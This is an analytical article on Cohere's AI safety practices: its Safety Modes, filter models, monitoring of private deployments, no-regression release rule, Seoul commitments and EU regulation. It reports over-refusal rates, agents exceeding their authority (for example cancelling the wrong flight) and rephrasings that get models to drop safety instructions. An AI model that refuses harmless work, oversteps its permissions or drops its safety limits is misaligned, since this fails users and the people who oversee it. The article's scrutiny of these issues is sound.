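The modes have become less adjustable since their launch. Customers could originally opt out, which omitted the safety instruction from the preamble. With Command R7B, released in late 2024, and newer models, they can only choose between strict and contextual.

A more serious restriction is that requests using tools or supplied documents always run in contextual mode, whichever mode the customer has chosen. Tools let a model search a database or change an order, for example, and supplied documents give it material to answer from. Cohere describes the modes as "not yet configurable" in these cases, so the company may intend to change this. For now, a developer who selects strict mode and later connects the bot to a product manual gets contextual mode instead, and could easily fail to notice.

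This undermines the example Cohere used to justify the feature. A useful customer service bot has to look up orders and read manuals. A journalist's editing tool may well work from supplied documents too, in which case both products run in the same mode.

It also conflicts with Cohere's own advice. Cohere describes strict mode as ideal for "general and enterprise use" and contextual mode as suited to entertainment, creative work and education. But Cohere mainly sells document search and agents to enterprises. Oracle's *Cohere Command A (New)*, a guide for customers who use the model through Oracle's cloud, states more plainly that contextual mode permits profanity, some toxic content, and sexually explicit and violent material. A bot answering from a manual is unlikely to produce any of this on its own, though a customer might try to make it do so.

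Businesses can also write their own rules in the preamble, such as a ban on swearing or on subjects unrelated to the product. These rules can be much more specific than Cohere's two modes, but the published test scores do not cover them. Cohere's testers looked for cases where a model stopped following a safety instruction because somebody had rephrased it, and Cohere says it turned the results into a test for later models. A customer who writes new rules should test them in the same way.

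The larger problem for agents is that the modes cover subjects rather than actions. Neither instruction tells an agent which records it may open, how much money it may refund or when it must ask a person. An agent could cancel the wrong passenger's flight without breaking a rule in either mode. The most important controls for agents are permissions and human approval for high-stakes actions, which the customer has to set up separately. Safety Modes therefore cover only a small part of what Goldfarb-Tarrant means by deployment context.

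Some models can reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering. Cohere warns that it has not optimised Safety Modes for Command A Reasoning when this feature is on, and advises customers to monitor the model closely in sensitive settings. The warning does not mention Command A+, which can also reason, so it is unclear whether Cohere has fixed the problem or just hasn't updated the page.

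### A separate filter

A business could instead use a second model to check users' requests and the main model's answers. This would work with documents and tools, and the business could set how strict the checks are, though the evidence suggests that changing the strictness is harder than it sounds.

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 4,000 examples, half of them requests alone and half requests with answers. They sorted the examples into five levels of severity and drew the line between safe and unsafe in three different places. They scored the filters by F1, which combines how many unsafe items a filter catches with how often its warnings are right. On requests, the F1 score of one leading filter, Qwen3Guard, fell by 19.2% between the strict and loose settings. The score of GPT-5, a general model given written rules for each setting, was more than 8%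 lower in its worst setting than in its best.

The researchers did not test Cohere's models, and judging a text is a different task from answering a request. But GPT-5's result is a reason to doubt that a model will reliably apply a new standard just because its instructions describe it.

Ding and colleagues' own filter, FlexGuard, gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, and the customer chooses the cutoff. A strict service might block everything scoring 20 or above, and a loose one everything scoring 60 or above. They found that this was more accurate and held up better when the standard changed. FlexGuard offers many more settings than Cohere's two, but the business still has to choose one, and Cohere said its customers found that decision difficult.

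### Who watches a private deployment

Even a well-chosen setting sometimes fails, so someone has to watch for failures. Where Cohere can see how people use its models, it says it looks for attempts to obtain harmful content and cuts off accounts that abuse the system. Where a customer runs the model privately or through another company's platform, the customer is responsible for monitoring. Cohere says it works with these customers to make sure they understand this.

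Cohere says most customers use its models in their own environments, where Cohere has no access to what they type. Privacy is one of the main things these customers pay for. A hospital, for example, would have good reason to object if Cohere read its patients' records.

The arrangement has advantages. An employer knows who its staff are and what they should be doing, so it can recognise misuse that would look innocent to Cohere, and it can discipline those responsible. But a company that buys a model because it has no AI specialists may have no one who can design a monitoring system. Cohere will also learn about a failure only if the customer reports it, which makes it harder to find a weakness that shows up once or twice at each of a hundred companies.

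Cohere sees still less of how customers use its newer products, even when it manages the infrastructure. Its Model Vault service stores no prompts or responses by default, so Cohere has no record to review after an incident. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see conversations in the encrypted version. Since 2026 the service has also run models from other developers, such as DeepSeek and Mistral. The `safety_mode` parameter works only with Cohere's own models, so customers who choose another developer's model must set its limits some other way.

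People who download a model have the most freedom. Cohere explains how to use both modes with the downloadable version of Command A, but the safety instruction there is just text that the user can include, rewrite or leave out.

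## How Cohere sets priorities and decides on release

Safety tests run on the same expensive processors as the rest of an AI company's work. Goldfarb-Tarrant said at Chatham House that a shortage of computing power usually held back both her team and Cohere as a whole, but she didn't think more of it would fix everything. She compared it to rocket fuel, saying that a lab can make a car faster by attaching a rocket or by improving the car's shape. She thought her industry relied heavily on the first approach. For business customers, she wanted more of the second, such as better ways to check a model's output.

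There are too few processors to run every worthwhile test, so someone has to choose which ones to run. Goldfarb-Tarrant said that companies in a race follow the market, which is an imperfect guide to the public good.

### What contracts require

A couple of times, contracts required Goldfarb-Tarrant to build a safety feature. The requirements came from older laws, including those on discrimination and transparency about insider trading. She had usually built the feature already because she cared about it, but she was glad it was required.

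This is an anecdote, and she named neither the customers nor the features, but it suggests how older discrimination laws can shape AI. A bank answers to its regulator for discrimination, so it writes that duty into its contract, and the safety team no longer has to justify the work in every budget. Without that requirement, a feature might depend on one manager's conscience and could disappear when she leaves.

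Cohere's customers mostly ask for protection against harms they would be held responsible for. A bank, for example, has little reason to pay Cohere to protect a stranger from a fraudster who has downloaded a model's weights.

The safety framework Cohere published in February 2025 aims to prevent harmful output in the languages its customers use, make models follow the limits customers set, and keep over-refusal low. Cohere says its customers' priorities informed all three aims.

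### From testing to launch

Cohere tests a model throughout development, and its modelling staff run a final evaluation of performance and safety shortly before launch. For major releases, an outside firm also runs a penetration test, in which it tries to break into the container, the software package in which a customer receives the model, as an attacker would. Red teaming continues before and after launch, sometimes with outsiders such as NIST, the American standards agency.

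If a test shows that a model has got worse at something, Cohere says it investigates and fixes the problem before release. A model is ready when the tests show "no significant regressions" from previously launched versions, a standard Cohere calls its "bright line". The chief executive delegates the final decision to the Chief Scientist. Customers can also run their own tests.

The outside check that Cohere promises for major releases covers whether someone can break into the package, but not whether the model inside gives dangerous advice. The staff who build the model also run its final safety evaluation. Cohere does not say what part the head of safety plays, so it is unclear whether Goldfarb-Tarrant could stop a launch. The framework also has no role for a chief AI officer, the post Joelle Pineau now holds.

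Cohere (2025) described the framework as a first version when announcing it, and promised updates. It appears not to have published another version since.

In the same announcement, Cohere said it was "not focused on speculative risks". It doubted the research on catastrophes, and customers such as banks and public agencies want evidence that a safeguard works. Cohere can show them a test result or a penetration report, but no one can audit a guess about what a future model might do.

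That is a reasonable way to choose evidence, but every release decision relies partly on prediction. Testing a model on résumés before launch is useful only because the results may predict what will happen in a customer's HR department. Cohere already accepts some of this uncertainty for ordinary harms.

### What Cohere promised in Seoul

Cohere had made a broader promise in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Twelve, including Cohere, have published the safety policies they promised, but Mistral and several other signatories have not.

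Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the AGORA policy database reproduces, companies were to publish a policy, set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. In the extreme, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Most larger labs use capability thresholds for this. A lab names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if the model has it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes an unusually exact threshold from OpenAI for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it helps produce an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and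 can keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI says it will halt further development at its critical thresholds.

Cohere's framework has no such threshold and no policy for pausing. The company has a possible defence, because the Seoul text applies only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and Cohere's probably do not. But Cohere linked the framework to the Seoul commitments when announcing it, and it would be odd to claim credit for keeping those commitments and then argue that they never applied.

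Cohere could also have written thresholds that suited its own approach. The Seoul text allows companies to base them on deployment contexts as well as on capabilities. Cohere might have said, for example, that it would not release an agent able to change patient records until the agent had completed a set number of trials without making an unauthorised change. Goldfarb-Tarrant's view that risk depends on the setting is therefore compatible with having thresholds.

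Other companies' thresholds are often weak. Stelling and colleagues found that most used vague terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. A threshold is also useful only if the company keeps it when it becomes inconvenient. xAI put specific thresholds in a draft, released a model that exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and left them out of the final version. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length.

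### The lowest score of twelve

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic led with 34%, and the median was 18%.

Cohere had the best score for setting priorities among risks, at 75%, because it rates harms by likelihood and severity and explains how it chooses between them. But the researchers found the no-regression test vague and thought it left the company a lot of discretion. They also noted that Cohere sets aside certain catastrophic risks without saying what results, in biology or any other field, would bring those risks back into the release process.

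The ranking warrants some caution. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Many of the criteria also reflect the assumption that a company should prepare for catastrophes, which Cohere disputes. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

Cohere's 7% score for governance is harder to excuse. The criteria include internal audits, board oversight and protection for employees who report problems, all of which even a company worried only about biased hiring software would need.

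Few other assessments include Cohere. The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, graded eight companies in December 2025 but did not include Cohere.

### The no-regression test in practice

Cohere's own results for Command A, from tests without a preamble, show what the rule can and can't do. Command R+ Refresh is the large model that came before Command A.

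| Rate of safe answers | Command R+ Refresh | Command A | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 47.3% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 45.9% | 87.5% | 98.5% |
| Misinformation | 42.3% | 67.9% | 76.9% |
| Sexual content | 5.1% | 63.1% | 94.4% |
| Self-harm | 21.9% | 61.2% | 90.4% |
| Total printed by Cohere | 30.2% | 70.4% | 80.0% |
| Average of the five rates | 32.5% | 73.9% | 90.7% |

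The last row is there because Cohere's totals don't match its category rates. Cohere says each total is an equally weighted average of the categories, but the rates printed for Command A average 73.9%, not 70.4%. The totals for the other eight large models in the comparison are also too low, while those for the five small models match apart from rounding. Cohere doesn't explain the difference. Command A is third among the large models with either the printed totals or the recalculated averages, but recalculating increases Claude's lead over it from about 10 points to about 17.

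Command A improved greatly in every category, so it passed this test easily. But the bar was low, because Command R+ Refresh, without a preamble, gave unsafe answers to more than half of the prompts about child sexual exploitation. A successor that did so half the time would also have passed. The rule compares a model with Cohere's earlier models, so it can't establish whether either model was safe enough to release.

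Much also depends on the word "significant", which Cohere does not define. Suppose the old model answers 90% of a test's 500 prompts safely and the new one answers 87% safely. An ordinary statistical comparison of two independent samples would not show a significant decline, but four releases in a row with the same three-point drop would lower the rate to 78%. Cohere could detect this cumulative decline by comparing each model with all its predecessors instead of just the latest, but its wording, "previously launched model versions", could mean either.

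When one score rises and another falls, somebody has to decide which change matters more. Command A became safer but also more prone to over-refusal. The trade-off was sharper in Command R7B, which came out before Cohere published the rule. It was much safer than the older Command R Refresh, but it refused 11.8% of the harmless prompts in Cohere's internal set, compared with 2.4% for the older model. Both launches may have been sensible despite the increase in over-refusal.

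Cohere highlighted a different measure, on which Command A beat every large rival. A panel of AI judges compared two models' answers to the same prompt and chose the safer one, or the better written one if both were equally safe. Claude won 26.4% of its comparisons with Command A. The measure rewards a model for being helpful on a difficult subject, which businesses want, but a gain in quality could hide a small loss of safety.

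A more capable model could also be more dangerous and still pass all of these tests. If two models each answer 10% of requests for malware, the one that writes better code will do more harm. Capability thresholds are meant for this case. Cohere could use both methods, since the no-regression test applies to every release, while a threshold has no effect until a model approaches it.

Without published safety results for Command A+, outsiders have little chance to check how Cohere applies the rule now.

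### Regulation and the counting of arithmetic

Goldfarb-Tarrant wants regulation to fill the gaps that markets leave. She thought the EU was right to do something with its AI Act but disliked some technical details, especially the limit based on training computation, which she called "dumb". She said she had argued against it too many times and had clearly lost.

She expected the limit to age as badly as old American rules on government software. She blamed those rules' overly specific technical requirements for programs that still work poorly. The limit also gives a regulator no information about how people will use the model.

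The EU's limit is 10²⁵ steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights in a model times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, used in training. By that estimate, a model with Command A's 111 billion weights would exceed the limit at about 15 trillion tokens. The Act presumes that a model above the limit poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

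Regulators can use a limit like this to pick out models that deserve a closer look, even if it doesn't measure danger accurately. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against the hardware and the bills. Computing on this scale is expensive, so the rule also spares most universities and small firms. Test scores are closer to what regulators care about, but they arrive later and are easier for a developer to manipulate.

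The EU's rules also let a developer argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold, and let the European Commission add models below the threshold or change it. This partly answers the complaint about ageing, but it doesn't help much with a small model that gains dangerous abilities through better methods or tools, unless officials notice. At Chatham House, Goldfarb-Tarrant said that rules should age well and impose burdens that relate to real risk, but proposed no replacement measure.

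Another part of the Act is much closer to her idea of deployment context, because it puts duties on AI systems according to their use. Recruitment is among the uses it treats as high-risk. But the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. The fines make safety promises somewhat enforceable, but also give a company's lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague.

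### When safety became security

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. An audience member at Chatham House said this shift was keeping her up at night. Goldfarb-Tarrant had mixed feelings about it. She thought the motive was mainly geopolitical and that subjects such as discrimination were out of favour. When the moderator asked whether safety was now "woke", Goldfarb-Tarrant said that was exactly right.

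She saw security as useful common ground between people who worried about the future and people who worried about the present, because cybercrime is already happening and could get much worse.

Cohere had made a similar change in vocabulary. It calls its policy a "secure AI" framework and describes itself as "security-first". But it kept discrimination among its main risks, so adopting the new term need not mean dropping earlier concerns.

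### Cohere's priorities in 2026

Governments became more important to Cohere in 2026, and they had their own requirements. In May, Cohere announced that it had achieved FedRAMP High authorization, a security approval that lets American federal agencies use its models for sensitive unclassified work. It did so through Second Front, whose platform already meets many of the government's requirements, so Cohere did not have to satisfy all of them separately. Goldfarb-Tarrant described this sort of market pressure, in which a large customer has a clear standard. But FedRAMP covers the protection of systems and data, and does not test whether a model summarises job applications fairly.

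The agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, and its promise of "sovereign AI", are consistent with this. But a ministry can have control over a model without the model behaving well.

Cybersecurity has moved up too, judging by Gomez's September warning about cheaper attacks, although the 2025 framework had rated malware unlikely in business use.

Agents, which Cohere now promotes through Command A+ and North, are the biggest test of its release process. When a company gives agents a new power, such as making payments, the no-regression test has no earlier version to compare them with. The safeguards Cohere listed beside "excessive agency" in 2025 are mostly filters, human review of outputs and isolated computing environments. They include no rule about which actions an agent must ask permission to take.
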